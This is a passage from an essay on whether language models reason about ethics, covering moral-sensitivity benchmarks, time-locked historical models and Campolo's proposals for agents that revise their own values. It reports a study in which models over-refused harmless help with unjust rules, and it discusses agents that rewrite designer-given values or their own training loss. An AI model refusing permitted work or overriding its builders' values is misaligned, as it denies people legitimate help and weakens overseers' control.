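In the first experiment, six models and 22 members of the public answered questions covering all five tasks for 12 published cases. The researchers used each model's first answer but chose the best human answer to each case. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them. No model was significantly worse than the humans at any task, and each was significantly better at one or more. GPT-4o was better at four.

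The second experiment used 12 new cases based on unpublished stories. GPT-4o rewrote them to remove morally loaded language, and a moral philosopher selected the best. According to an earlier version of the paper, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), the researchers deliberately included irrelevant information in the cases. For this experiment, they also collected answers from professional philosophers.

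The table shows how often a judge would be expected to prefer each model's list of relevant features to the one written by a member of the public. The figures are converted from the study's estimates, and a dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
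| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

On the new cases, Claude and Gemini were also worse than the public at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from the public at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better at noticing missing information, so the weakness was mainly in identifying which features mattered.

Memory could explain part of the decline, because the models could not have read the new cases. But the second experiment also removed the loaded words and made the relevant facts harder to find, so it can't show which change caused the decline. If the missing words were responsible, the models had been completing patterns. Memory alone also can't explain why three models still matched the public on cases they had never seen. The differences are also fairly small, since even Claude's list would win about two comparisons in five. With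 only 12 cases in each experiment, a few unusual stories could have affected the result.

### Does the weakness persist?

The six models in that study are now old. Seth Lazar, whose research group ran it, has since helped to test eight newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to generate thousands of short moral cases and kept 1,000. They asked each model to list the morally relevant features of every case, then asked again after adding a distraction, which could be an unrelated emotional story, scattered irrelevant details or an old conversation about something else.

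The comparison was fully automated. A separate program turned each feature into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers measured how similar the features from the two versions were. A score of 1 means an exact match. Features from unrelated cases scored about 0.61 on average, while those from the clean and noisy versions of the same case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not their general content. A much smaller and older model did far worse, with some scores no higher than those for unrelated cases.

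This is encouraging, but the measure could miss a serious mistake. Suppose a model lists ten features of the clean case but leaves out the one that should decide the case when it lists features of the noisy version. If the other nine match perfectly and the missing one scores 0.6 against its nearest substitute, the average is (9 × 1 + 0.6)/10 = 0.96. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may be too coarse to detect some moral changes. They also point out that a model could score as perfectly stable by producing the same generic list every time.

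A model might also notice the same features but weigh them differently. The emotional stories came from an earlier study by Shaw and colleagues. Zhu and Lazar (2026) report in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the study found such distractions could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. The two results are compatible, because someone who has just read a sad story may still see that a man lied and stole but be more inclined to forgive him.

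Newer models therefore seem much less likely to lose track of what matters when a written case contains distractions. The newer study did not include people, so nobody has shown that models now beat them on such cases. Lazar nevertheless says in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that models beat humans, including philosophers, at identifying the morally relevant features of written cases. His group's earlier experiment doesn't support this for new cases, where no model was significantly better than the public and the philosophers did no better than the public.

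The question is even less settled outside written cases. Zhu and Lazar cite EgoNormia, a test in which models that process images had to judge how to behave in scenes filmed from a first-person view. The models performed far below humans. Lazar thinks many of the test's multiple-choice questions were ambiguous, so his group has labelled 190 video clips for a new test that asks models for their own analysis. He says the new test does not yet support definite conclusions about how well models reason from what they see.

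### Marking the working

One way to check whether a model is repeating answers it has read is to examine its reasoning. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this for moral dilemmas. Human experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for 1,000 cases, specifying what a good analysis should include or avoid. Another model then checked whether each answer met them.

According to *Language Model Moral Competence*, a literature review by Lazar's MINT Lab, models met 77.5 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 41.5 per cent of those for logical reasoning. This gap looks more like a learned habit of sounding responsible than like reasoning, but it could also mean that experts wrote stricter criteria for logic than for harm.

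Zhu and Lazar argue that the test underestimated the models. The experts wrote checklists while the models wrote essays, and a good essay leaves many considerations out. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write checklists too, the models' checklists covered most of what the experts had included. The scores below, out of 100, come from a sample of 100 cases.

| Model | Essay | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
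| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The bottom two rows make this result less impressive. LLaMA 3.2 3B is tiny by current standards, but its checklists were nearly as good as those of the leading models. It seems much more likely that writing a checklist mostly requires knowing which considerations tend to come up in dilemmas than that such a small model can do sophisticated moral reasoning. Zhu and Lazar themselves say that writing a checklist demonstrates a model's knowledge, whereas writing an analysis requires it to organise that knowledge.

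They also found that models included more than twice as many unique considerations as the experts, but most of the extra ones were general advice about good thinking, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or separating facts from assumptions. The experts contributed 917 unique points on consequences, harms and benefits, and the models contributed 878.

Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite 44 per cent of the experts' criteria, on the grounds that they were too specific, and had another model check the changes. The average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. The rise suggests that awkward wording had lowered the scores, but making the criteria easier would also raise them. On the revised test, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, so the test hardly distinguishes a weak model from a strong one.

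Another benchmark, AMAEval, separates two kinds of reasoning that a checklist combines. In deductive moral reasoning, a model applies a principle to a case. For example, if it is told that courts must ignore confessions made under torture and that a woman confessed on the rack, it should conclude that the court must ignore her confession. In abductive reasoning, it has to work out which principle or explanation best fits the case. Galatolo and colleagues (2025) found that openly available models varied widely in performance and were particularly weak at abduction. Similarly, in Kilov's new cases, models had more trouble finding what mattered than reasoning from it.

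### Rules that deserve to be broken

A machine in 1500 would have had to recognise that a law could be unjust. Lazar describes a study of whether current models can tell when a rule should be obeyed. His group wrote requests for help getting around rules that were absurd, unjust or illegitimate, or that should have had an exception, and made sure that helping would hurt nobody. For comparison, they included requests that a model should refuse.

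OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds of request at nearly the same high rate. xAI's Grok helped with most of both. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better, though all the models were too protective of bad rules.

Pattern completion fits the GPT and Grok results well, since those models apparently responded to the fact that someone wanted to break a rule, whatever the rule was. But Lazar attributes the refusals to the later stages of training, and a model that refuses to help anyone break a rule might still be able to explain perfectly well why the rule is unjust. The mechanical clerk likewise concluded that the accused should go free, then drafted the death warrant.

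### Speaking as somebody else

In 2022, Gabriel Simmons asked models of the GPT-3 generation to discuss moral questions as a liberal or as a conservative. Their answers reflected the moral concerns that psychologists associate with each group, a result he called moral mimicry. A model's moral statement therefore need not express a settled view of its own. The model may still be able to reason, because working out what a conservative would say may take some reasoning, as arguing both sides of the witch trials did for the machine.

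Later studies have looked for a stable moral view behind models' answers. MINT Lab describes a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues that gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two questionnaires, one about abstract values, such as the importance of loyalty, and one about particular acts. Answers to the first explained 17 to 38 per cent of the variation in answers to the second in humans, and 1 to 10 per cent in the models. A model that had learned how people usually answer each questionnaire, but had no values connecting the two, would produce this result.

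In another study in the review, Samway and colleagues gave more than 50 models 640 versions of the trolley problem. The models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained an answer afterwards. At least some of the later explanations therefore probably did not describe what had led to the answer. Haidt argued much the same about the reasons people give for their moral judgments.

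Lazar's group has since tested newer models for coherence. They wrote series of seven statements in which one morally important quantity, such as the number of people saved, increased step by step. The models compared each statement with unrelated ones. If a model consistently favours saving more people, saving ten should beat the alternatives at least as often as saving two. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent for coherence, while a base model, which had learned only to predict text, scored 10 per cent. Something like a consistent set of values seems to emerge in training, although it has substantial gaps. Lazar suspects that the gaps are largest on subjects far from those developers covered when training the model's character, but his group has not yet tested this.

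*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models agree with people on real dilemmas when people agree with one another. When people disagree, models fail to reproduce the range of human opinion and rely on a narrower set of values. A system that had learned to give the most popular answer would behave this way, but so would a person with firm opinions, since no one person's judgments reproduce the disagreements of a whole society. The finding is useful for anyone who wants to survey public opinion with a chatbot, but it is weak evidence about whether the chatbot reasons.

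### Moral judgments without human labels

Developers usually teach chatbots which answers people approve of, but this teaching may not supply all of their apparent moral sense. Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) tried to draw moral judgments from base models, which have not had this teaching, without giving them any human verdicts to copy. Their method searches for a set of labels, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", in which the model can predict each label from the others. The resulting labels agreed well with human judgments on standard tests.

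This is good evidence that a model can learn to sort acts roughly as people do just by learning to predict text. It doesn't show that the model worked out its morality independently. The researchers did not supply verdicts, but the training text contained millions of them, from novels and newspapers to internet forums. The text may also have contained the tests themselves, in which case the search could partly have recovered answers the model had learned from its training text.

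A coherent set of labels can also be wrong. Suppose somebody trained a base model only on text written up to 1500 and used the same method to ask it about witches. The most coherent set of labels might well classify burning a witch, and torturing her to get a confession, as acceptable. The search would label these acts wrong only if it gave more weight to the rule against killing the innocent than to a great many statements about witches, and the method doesn't guarantee that. An abstract pattern learned from human writing is enough to explain the results so far.

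This explanation doesn't answer Lazar's question of why models pick up so much good moral reasoning from text that also contains so much bad reasoning. Perhaps good reasoning is more consistent, and therefore easier to learn as a single pattern, while bad arguments contradict one another in too many ways. Later training may also select the good reasoning from a mixture.

### When people prefer the machine's explanation

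People often like what models write about ethics. In a 2024 study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, 299 American adults read moral evaluations without knowing which were by GPT-4 and which by humans. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

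These studies show that models can write moral explanations people find persuasive. The models probably aren't recalling particular texts, at least when the questions are new, but they could be imitating thoughtful prose, because raters see only the finished explanation. Lazar says irrelevant factors such as length and style often sway such ratings. A columnist has limited space and may want to entertain readers, while a chatbot can mention every side of a question and sympathise with everybody involved.

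Kilov's first study has the same weakness, since its judges also compared finished answers. The judges did not rate professional philosophers above members of the public on any of the five abilities, which is another reason for caution. Philosophers may be no better than the public at judging everyday cases. But if they are better, the judges failed to notice, and their preference for a model's answer would be poor evidence that the model had reasoned well. The researchers used answers from only nine philosophers, too few to determine which explanation is right.

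The reasons a model gives for a verdict may not have influenced it, even if they are excellent. Suppose a model condemns a witch trial and says this is because the woman confessed under torture. An experimenter could change the story so that she confessed freely, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model becomes less critical. If it condemns the trial just as strongly and still cites torture, the model was only reciting an explanation. Nearly half of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed asked models to justify their verdicts, but none investigated whether the verdicts depended on those justifications.

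## Has a machine yet said anything morally new?

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. If that is true of all computers, any new moral claim a machine makes belongs to the person who programmed it.

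Alan Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him. He said that people who think this impossible assume that anyone who knows a set of facts sees all their consequences at once. He also asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching.

Surprise is a poor test of originality, since a program that adds random phrases to "it is wrong to" would surprise people. Turing's remark about teaching is more useful. Language models learn from examples, so Lovelace's objection to them has to be about the text they learned from rather than their programmers' orders.

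### Only recombining

Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* gives this newer version of the objection. It argues that language models can't write about breakthroughs that haven't happened because nobody has written about them yet, so at best a model can repeat or combine what researchers have predicted. In an example the article borrows from the writer Adam Mastroianni, someone in ancient Greece gives an AI everything humans knew at the time and asks how to land on the moon. The AI would answer that the moon is a god and nobody can land there.

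But the Greeks did not all agree about the moon. In the fifth century BC, Anaxagoras taught that it was made of earth. A machine trained on everything would have been trained on his view too, and might have reproduced it instead of the common one. This weakens the objection, but it also makes originality harder to prove, because a model that rejects the common view may be repeating a dissenter from its training text.

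People who reach new moral views also draw on existing rules and words. Friedrich Spee relied on the courts' own rule, Benjamin Lay relied on the golden rule, and the women who named sexual harassment combined two ordinary words. If using existing material rules out originality, none of these people were original.

A defender of the objection could say that Lay didn't rely only on reading, because he had seen the beatings in Barbados. That does distinguish him from a system that learns only from text. But many Pennsylvanians who later came to oppose slavery had never been to Barbados and relied on what others told them. Reading can therefore supply the facts for a new view, if somebody has written them down.

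"Recombination" could also mean, more narrowly, that a model can produce only small variations on what it has read, a claim that can be tested. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe language models that learned only from text published before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They showed such models a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. The models sometimes wrote correct programs for problems they had not been shown. The examples in the question helped, but no book from 1930 could have shown the models how to write Python. The evidence on whether a model can go as far beyond its reading in morals is less direct.

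### A third option

Suppose a nurse must choose between reporting a friend's dosing mistake and keeping quiet. A compromise would be to give the friend until morning to report it herself. A more inventive answer would be to ask why the hospital stores two strengths of the drug in identical bottles.

In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can produce both kinds of answer. They assembled 307 dilemmas, each with two opposing options. About half were based on film plots and half on situations an AI system might face. Graduate students and graduates wrote a compromise and a "reframed" alternative for 164 of the dilemmas, under supervision so that they could not use AI. Thirteen models wrote alternatives for the same 164, and the researchers compared three of these models with the human writers.

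Two raters scored 100 items for moral novelty, based on whether a reframed alternative introduced a moral principle or a way of deciding that neither original option contained. Other people, recruited online, compared pairs of alternatives. The percentages show how often each writer's reframed alternatives won.

| Writer | Moral novelty, out of 100 | Preferred overall | Preferred as more feasible |
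|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 66.5 | 23.7% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 91.0 | 67.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.8 | 55.2% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 82.3 | 53.5% | 33.8% |

The models did better than the humans at this task, but the humans were not professional ethicists and had about eight minutes per dilemma. The researchers also judged the alternatives only as text, and nobody tried to carry them out.

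A high novelty score means only that an idea was absent from the two options given. If a judge in 1631 had to choose between burning a woman and hanging her, "try her again without torture" would score well, even though Spee had just published a book attacking confessions made under torture. The raters were not asked whether anyone had proposed the principle before, and they came from the pool of people who had written the human alternatives. The study's philosophy specialists scored the alternatives on ethical checklists, not for novelty.

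The study's analysis of values does not reveal any new ones either. When GPT-5 reframed the film dilemmas, it appealed most often to justice and protection, at 22.7 per cent each. But a model had sorted every alternative into 16 fixed classes, so the analysis could not have recorded a value outside them.

In a separate test, people and 15 models chose among all four options for each dilemma. People chose one of the two added alternatives 60.4 per cent of the time when humans had written them and 62.2 per cent when GPT-5 had. For the models, the figures were 41.0 and 82.0 per cent. The two sets of alternatives belonged to different dilemmas, so Choi and colleagues do not claim that authorship caused the gap. But the gap is large enough that a test of moral originality should use human judges.

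### Common morals and new categories

Models give less varied answers when a question has no preset options to reject. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked people and models for the morals of 14 novels, each from a different country, using summaries translated into all 14 countries' languages. Three people gave a moral for each version, for a total of 588 human morals. The models had to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country would.

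The morals that GPT-4o and Gemini gave for stories were closer to the human morals than the human morals were to one another, and people tended to prefer the models' morals. But the models' morals varied markedly less from one language to another and relied on a narrower set of widely shared values. For an Egyptian story, GPT-4o answered in Arabic that seeking truth and inner freedom takes courage, and it gave almost the same answer in Czech. An Italian reader of the same story wrote that the meaning of life comes from one's passions.

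The human morals differed little between cultures. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, morals in different languages scored 0.42 on average. Morals in the same language scored only 0.011 higher, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Wu and Piper also discarded about 12 per cent of the human morals because they looked too much like AI output, which may have made the human morals seem more varied than they were. They repeated the analyses with the discarded morals included where they could.

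A machine would have had to reject the common view to condemn witch hunts in 1500, but these models moved towards the common view. That is some evidence against expecting moral originality from a model's ordinary answers. But varied answers aren't necessarily original. For example, one Dutch reader concluded that fate always finds you, which is not a new idea.

Models have also produced moral categories, which can matter more than single answers because people often need a category before they can see two wrongs as the same. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* (2025), a University of Haifa study, started with lists of acts thought to bring divine punishment, drawn from ancient Mesopotamia, Egypt and Israel and from contemporary ethnographic sources. AI models grouped the taboos into general categories, and human respondents and other models then tested the resulting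 inventory against existing theories of morality. The study reports that the inventory succeeded and that the models generated and used moral categories with human-like competence.

This inventory is new in a way the third options are not, because the researchers compared it with frameworks that scholars already use. But it describes what people have forbidden, and a historian could adopt it without changing her views about what is right or wrong. It would contribute to a new moral claim only if somebody used one of its categories to condemn or defend an act that nobody had put in that category before.

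### Models that have not read the answer

The witch-hunt challenge requires a machine that does not know what later generations decided. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to pretend not to know does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is connected to the question only through cause and effect. A model playing a judge of 1500 might never mention the end of the witch trials but still assume that torture produces false confessions. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare the problem to that of a historian who studies the Munich Agreement of 1938 and cannot forget the war that followed.

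The alternative is to train a model from scratch on old text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) calls this the only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism. The small model it describes, trained on books from 1880 to 1914, would have cost about $1,440 on commercial computers. Göttlich and colleagues at the University of Zurich have built a family of larger models called Ranke-4B. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, who built their own model called TypewriterLM, report in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) that the Ranke-4B cutoff dates range from 1913 to 1946.

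Luo and colleagues also gave several historical models multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Easy set, on which guessing would get roughly a quarter right.

| Model | Text it learned from | Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | London, 1800–1875 | 1.22 billion | 30.3% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | Victorian English, 1837–1899 | 0.34 billion | 33.9% |
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% |
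| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% |
| Talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

Some of the gap exists because the older texts lack modern science and wording. But the historical models also reason poorly by current standards, so if one of them defended an old injustice, that would be weak evidence about what a more capable machine could work out from the same books.

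None of the models in the table could be used for the witch-hunt challenge as Campolo set it. The earliest text in TypewriterLM's collection dates from 1700, about 70 years after Spee's book, and most of the collection is from the nineteenth century. A model limited to text from up to 1500 would have far less to learn from, because Europe had been printing with movable type for only about 50 years by then.

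Slavery and women's suffrage, the obvious subjects to ask these models about, would be poor tests of originality. TypewriterLM's text includes Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, where members argued about both. John Stuart Mill published *The Subjection of Women* in 1869, within the dates of every model in the table. A model that condemned slavery or supported votes for women could be repeating the side that was more persuasive or more common in its training text.

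Even concern about the suffering of wild animals, Campolo's present-day example, goes back to at least 1824, when the English writer Lewis Gompertz said that he would intervene if he saw one animal trying to devour another.

Talkie's reported answers about war resemble views that many people held in 1930. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports the model's prediction that a second world war is unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", and its warning of possible conflict between China and Japan.

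Historians want these models to reproduce the beliefs and moral judgments of their period, and Göttlich and colleagues say that time-locked models do so more reliably. If a model trained on text from before 1500 condemned the witch hunts, a historian would suspect a fault in its training data and would usually be right.

### How the answer gets in

Old text is often newer than its date suggests. The Decoder mentions books from the 1920s that gained new prefaces decades later, and library catalogues that give the wrong year. Talkie's developers used a program to remove such material, but information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations still got through. Luo and colleagues report that talkie could name the American president of 1936. Levine and colleagues call historical models "contamination-free by construction", but that is true only if every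 date is right.

A moral opinion can leak in the same way. A modern edition of a witch-hunters' manual may begin with a preface that condemns the book, and a model that had read the preface would already have the answer.

Modern values could also enter through the training that turns a text predictor into a conversational partner. Talkie's developers used etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and other old books for this, but had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, judge its answers. If Claude rated replies higher when they sounded fair-minded to a reader in 2026, the training would have strengthened modern values without teaching talkie any modern facts.

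TypewriterLM's developers tried to prevent this by controlling vocabulary. Each example answer in its training had to come from a passage written before 1913, and every word of the answer had to appear either in that passage or on a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". This keeps out words like "television", but it controls opinions less well, because a passage that argues against votes for women contains most of the words needed to argue for them. Claude Opus also wrote the questions, which people then checked for modern knowledge, and a modern model ranked the candidate answers.

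Developers can at least check for leaked facts. One method measures how much a description of an event surprises a model:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the description) ÷ length in bytes

A byte is roughly one letter. If a model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁰, the surprise is 120 ÷ 100 = 1.2 bits per byte. Luo and colleagues applied this measure to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Historical models' surprise was higher for events after their cutoff, while a modern model's stayed fairly flat. The researchers also asked the models directly about the events. These checks work because events such as wars have dates, but an opinion such as "torture is cruel" doesn't, so a model could pass both checks and still have been trained on a modern preface that states that opinion.

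### A test for a new moral claim

Levine and colleagues suggest testing originality by seeing whether a model can reach inventions made after its cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter, which he patented in 1935. They cite a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A moral version of this test would need at least six steps:

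1. Researchers choose a cutoff date, publish a list of every document in the training set, and train a model on nothing else.
2. Before questioning it, they list practices that most writers of the time accepted. Later generations came to condemn half of these and still accept the other half.
3. They search the training text for any condemnation of each practice, including paraphrases, and drop the practices for which they find one.
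4. They ask about the remaining practices in neutral language, many times, and keep every answer.
5. When the model condemns a practice, they ask for its argument, change a fact on which the argument depends, and see whether the verdict changes.
6. They look for leaks of later facts and later opinions.

The second step is meant to catch a model that condemns everything or condemns at random. Suppose 20 practices survive the search, ten of each kind. A model that tossed a coin for each would match later opinion on 16 or more only about 0.6 per cent of the time. A score that high would show that the model is not choosing at random, but not that its verdicts are correct, since later generations can also be wrong.

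Neutral questions matter because the person asking may give away the answer. "Should the court burn this woman?" invites an objection in a way that "What should the court do next?" does not. Ideally, the questioners would not know which practices later generations condemned, but for witch hunts such people are almost impossible to find. The next best option is a fixed list of questions, written in advance and used for every practice.

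Researchers must keep every answer because even unlikely sentences turn up if a model has enough chances. A model with a 1 per cent chance of condemning a practice in each attempt has a 63 per cent chance of condemning it at least once in 100 attempts. Talkie's developers counted a programming problem as solved if the model got it right at least once in 100 tries. That is reasonable for programs because a computer can pick out the one that works. If a person has to pick out the one good moral claim from 100 answers, the person has done the part Margaret Boden thought hardest to give to a machine.

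The sixth step needs more than a check on dates. Researchers could train several copies of the model and add sentences condemning one practice to the training text, ten for one copy and a thousand for another. If ten were enough to make a model condemn the practice, the search in the third step would have to be able to find ten such sentences among billions of words.

The same idea could help with the shortage of old text. Researchers could use everything written up to 1900, instead of stopping in 1500, and remove every passage that criticises the witch hunts. The model would have much more to learn from, but its training text would also include Mill on liberty and two centuries of argument about torture. Condemning witch hunts would then be a smaller step than it was for anyone in 1500. Researchers would have to say how much smaller, perhaps by removing those arguments too and checking whether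 the model still produced the condemnation.

A model that passed this test would have made moral claims that were new to it but not to the record, because the researchers would have chosen practices that people had already condemned. Nobody could draw up such a list in advance for claims new to the record, so specialists would have to take a claim that a current model had made and search for anyone who had made it first, as patent examiners search for earlier inventions. The published comparisons do not include such a search. Choi and colleagues measured novelty against two options, and Wu and Piper measured variety against other readers.

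A search of the record finds only what people wrote down and others kept. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* notes that the characters talkie produces tend to have the occupations of well-off, literate people, such as physician, journalist and gentleman. If a woman on a plantation in Barbados had an argument against slavery that Lay never thought of, and nobody wrote it down, a machine that made the same argument in 2026 would appear to be the first.

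## Would the human route to new moral views work in a machine?

Campolo thinks a machine could reach new moral views much as people do, by reasoning about what it has learned until its values change. Since 2021 he has made three proposals about what kind of machine could do this.

### A scientist without moral instructions

In 2021 Campolo suggested using AI to test epistemic naturalism, the view that people can know moral facts by observing the world. Engineers would build a "Scientist AI" that uses the scientific method to develop accurate models of the world and need not share human emotions or biases. After it had studied the world, or a realistic simulation, they would search its knowledge for moral statements. Finding one such as "pain is bad" would support naturalism. If they found none, or only a summary of what people prefer, naturalism would lose credibility. If critics disputed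 the result, the engineers could change the design slightly and run the experiment again.

One reader objected that a neural network doesn't store its knowledge in English, so an investigator might find only that one internal feature connects to another. There might be hundreds of features close to "murder" and none that matched the word exactly. Campolo replied that he knew about this problem.

Plain sentences would also be hard to interpret. Suppose the machine had studied a town in 1500 and investigators found the sentence "burning witches is good" in it. The sentence could be the machine's own conclusion or its shorthand for what the townspeople believed, and the shorthand would be enough to predict what they did next. Harman would expect a good scientist not to need the moral conclusion, and Sturgeon would disagree, so which of the two the machine wrote could depend on what the engineers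 had taught it to count as an explanation.

Scientist AI might also know moral facts without acting on them. Campolo therefore described a second agent, which starts with a drive for knowledge but can give itself new goals and treats its own preferences as an unsolved problem. He claims that if naturalism is true, some agent of this kind would learn moral facts and act on them. He admits that it would be hard to define "act according to what you believe is important" without telling the agent what is important.

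Another reader pointed out that human philosophers already reason this way, and argued that their theories have all been too vague, dependent on the speaker's intuitions, or catastrophic if a powerful machine followed them exactly. Campolo answered that the machine could write its conclusions in a text window, without any power over the world. That would make it much safer, but people would still have to decide which conclusions to accept.

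### An agent that can change its own values

In *Free agents*, Campolo describes an agent with a model of the world, a mental workspace in which it learns to reason, and an evaluation that assigns values to states of the world and drives its actions. The designer chooses the first values, but the agent's own reasoning can later change them.

His toy version is a map in which each point is a state of the world, with a number for how desirable it is, and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. The agent tends to move towards states with higher numbers. It can also perform "mental actions", such as copying information into the workspace, altering it, or comparing it with something in memory. It starts without any information about what these do, and learns to use them because they help it reach better states. Together they can carry out any computation that fits in its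 memory, so it can use them for more than planning.

Suppose someone builds a clerk of this kind for a court in 1500 and gives "the woman burns" a value of +5 and "the woman goes free" a value of 0. An ordinary planning program would look for the quickest route to a burning. The free agent might also work out that its builders valued burnings because they trusted confessions, realise that torture makes confessions worthless, and change the +5 to −5.

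The toy model allows this revision but doesn't explain why it would happen. The clerk could just as easily reason that burnings are popular and raise the +5 to +8. To fill the gap, Campolo suggests assuming that the agent will form beliefs about value that change its evaluation, or building in a mechanism that makes it act on such beliefs. In 2025 he added a note that the toy model leaves many details underspecified. For example, a reader pointed out in a comment on *Free agents* that neither the map nor the numbers can represent uncertainty or rival hypotheses, so a clerk that was 60 per cent confident that burnings were terrible couldn't record its doubt.

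Whether an agent revises its values also depends on its surroundings. In a very simple world, where built-in rules worked as well as reasoning, the agent would have no incentive to learn to reason, so it would never revise its values. Campolo expects the real world to be complicated enough to provide that incentive.

He also suggests a version that uses language models. Developers train a model by adjusting it to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far its output is from what they want. Someone could show a model the formula for its own loss and ask which formula would produce a more moral model. They would then train a new model with that formula and repeat the process. This is much closer to something engineers could build, but the person asking has already told the model to aim at being moral, and the model's idea of what that means comes largely from human writing.

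### From knowledge to moral action

In August 2025 Campolo published a bolder claim, which is also the title of the post: *With enough knowledge, any conscious agent acts morally*. By acting morally he means something modest. The agent gives weight to the good and bad experiences of others fairly impartially, avoids what almost everyone would recognise as very bad, such as killing many people for fun, and does so because of its own view of what matters. His argument runs roughly as follows:

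1. The agent is conscious, and some of its experiences feel good or bad.
2. It can tell what it does from what happens to it, and what it knows affects what it does.
3. It gains knowledge from experience and from reasoning about experience.
4. Accurate beliefs generally help it get what it wants, so it has an incentive to learn which ways of forming beliefs are reliable and to act on the results. With enough knowledge, it becomes rational.
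5. It knows what suffering feels like, and it can learn that others suffer too.
6. Once it knows this, suffering affects its decisions even when somebody else is the one suffering.
7. Good and bad experiences seem to it to matter more than anything else.
8. It therefore judges outcomes by the experiences they contain, whoever has them, and acts accordingly.

The early steps are plausible for most agents. The move from the agent's own suffering to everyone's is much harder to justify, and Campolo supports it with a thought experiment. In the first case, you will suffer terribly unless you press a button, and almost anyone would press it. In the second, a stranger will suffer instead, and you will feel no guilt or empathy whatever you do. He thinks that if you would still press the button, your knowledge of what suffering is like must be guiding you in both cases.

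Most readers would probably press it, but pressing requires no sacrifice, so even a very slight concern for strangers would be enough. Readers have also cared about other people all their lives, and they can't stop just because Campolo asks them to imagine feeling no empathy. An agent that had never cared about anyone else might know exactly how much the stranger would suffer and have no preference either way.

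Campolo gives a similar answer to the objection that some people knowingly cause suffering. He says their knowledge is nowhere near complete, and asks whether the most immoral person imaginable would stay the same after spending a week living through the worst experiences any human has ever had. That person might change, but the week could work the way a burn teaches a child to avoid a stove, so the change wouldn't show that reasoning about the new knowledge had caused it. His example also means that "enough knowledge" may include experiences that a machine without feelings could never have.

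### A bet against nihilism

An agent might conclude instead that nothing matters. Campolo answers with a wager. Suppose the agent is 95 per cent confident that nothing matters and 5 per cent confident that suffering does. If suffering matters, pressing the button to save the stranger is worth 100. The expected value of pressing it is:

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 5

Not pressing the button is worth 0 on either view. Pressing it is the better choice however confident the agent is that nothing matters, because nihilism gives the agent no reason to do anything else.

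The calculation changes if the agent takes a third view seriously. Suppose it is 6 per cent confident that only stamps matter, which leaves 89 per cent for nihilism, and that pressing the button would destroy a stamp collection worth 100 on that view. The expected value of pressing it is now 5 − 6 = −1. Campolo thinks the moral view deserves far more credence than a view like this. If good and bad experiences were unimportant, he would expect human philosophy to contain convincing arguments for that, but most traditions take such experiences seriously, including religions that threaten punishment after death. This is a fair argument against the stamp view for human beings, but creatures with human feelings produced all of those traditions, so their agreement is weaker evidence about what a very different mind would find plausible.

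An agent could also want stamps without believing that they matter. Nihilism would take away its reasons for collecting them, but the agent might still want them just as much. The wager doesn't show that a small chance of doing something important would outweigh that desire.

### The stamp collector

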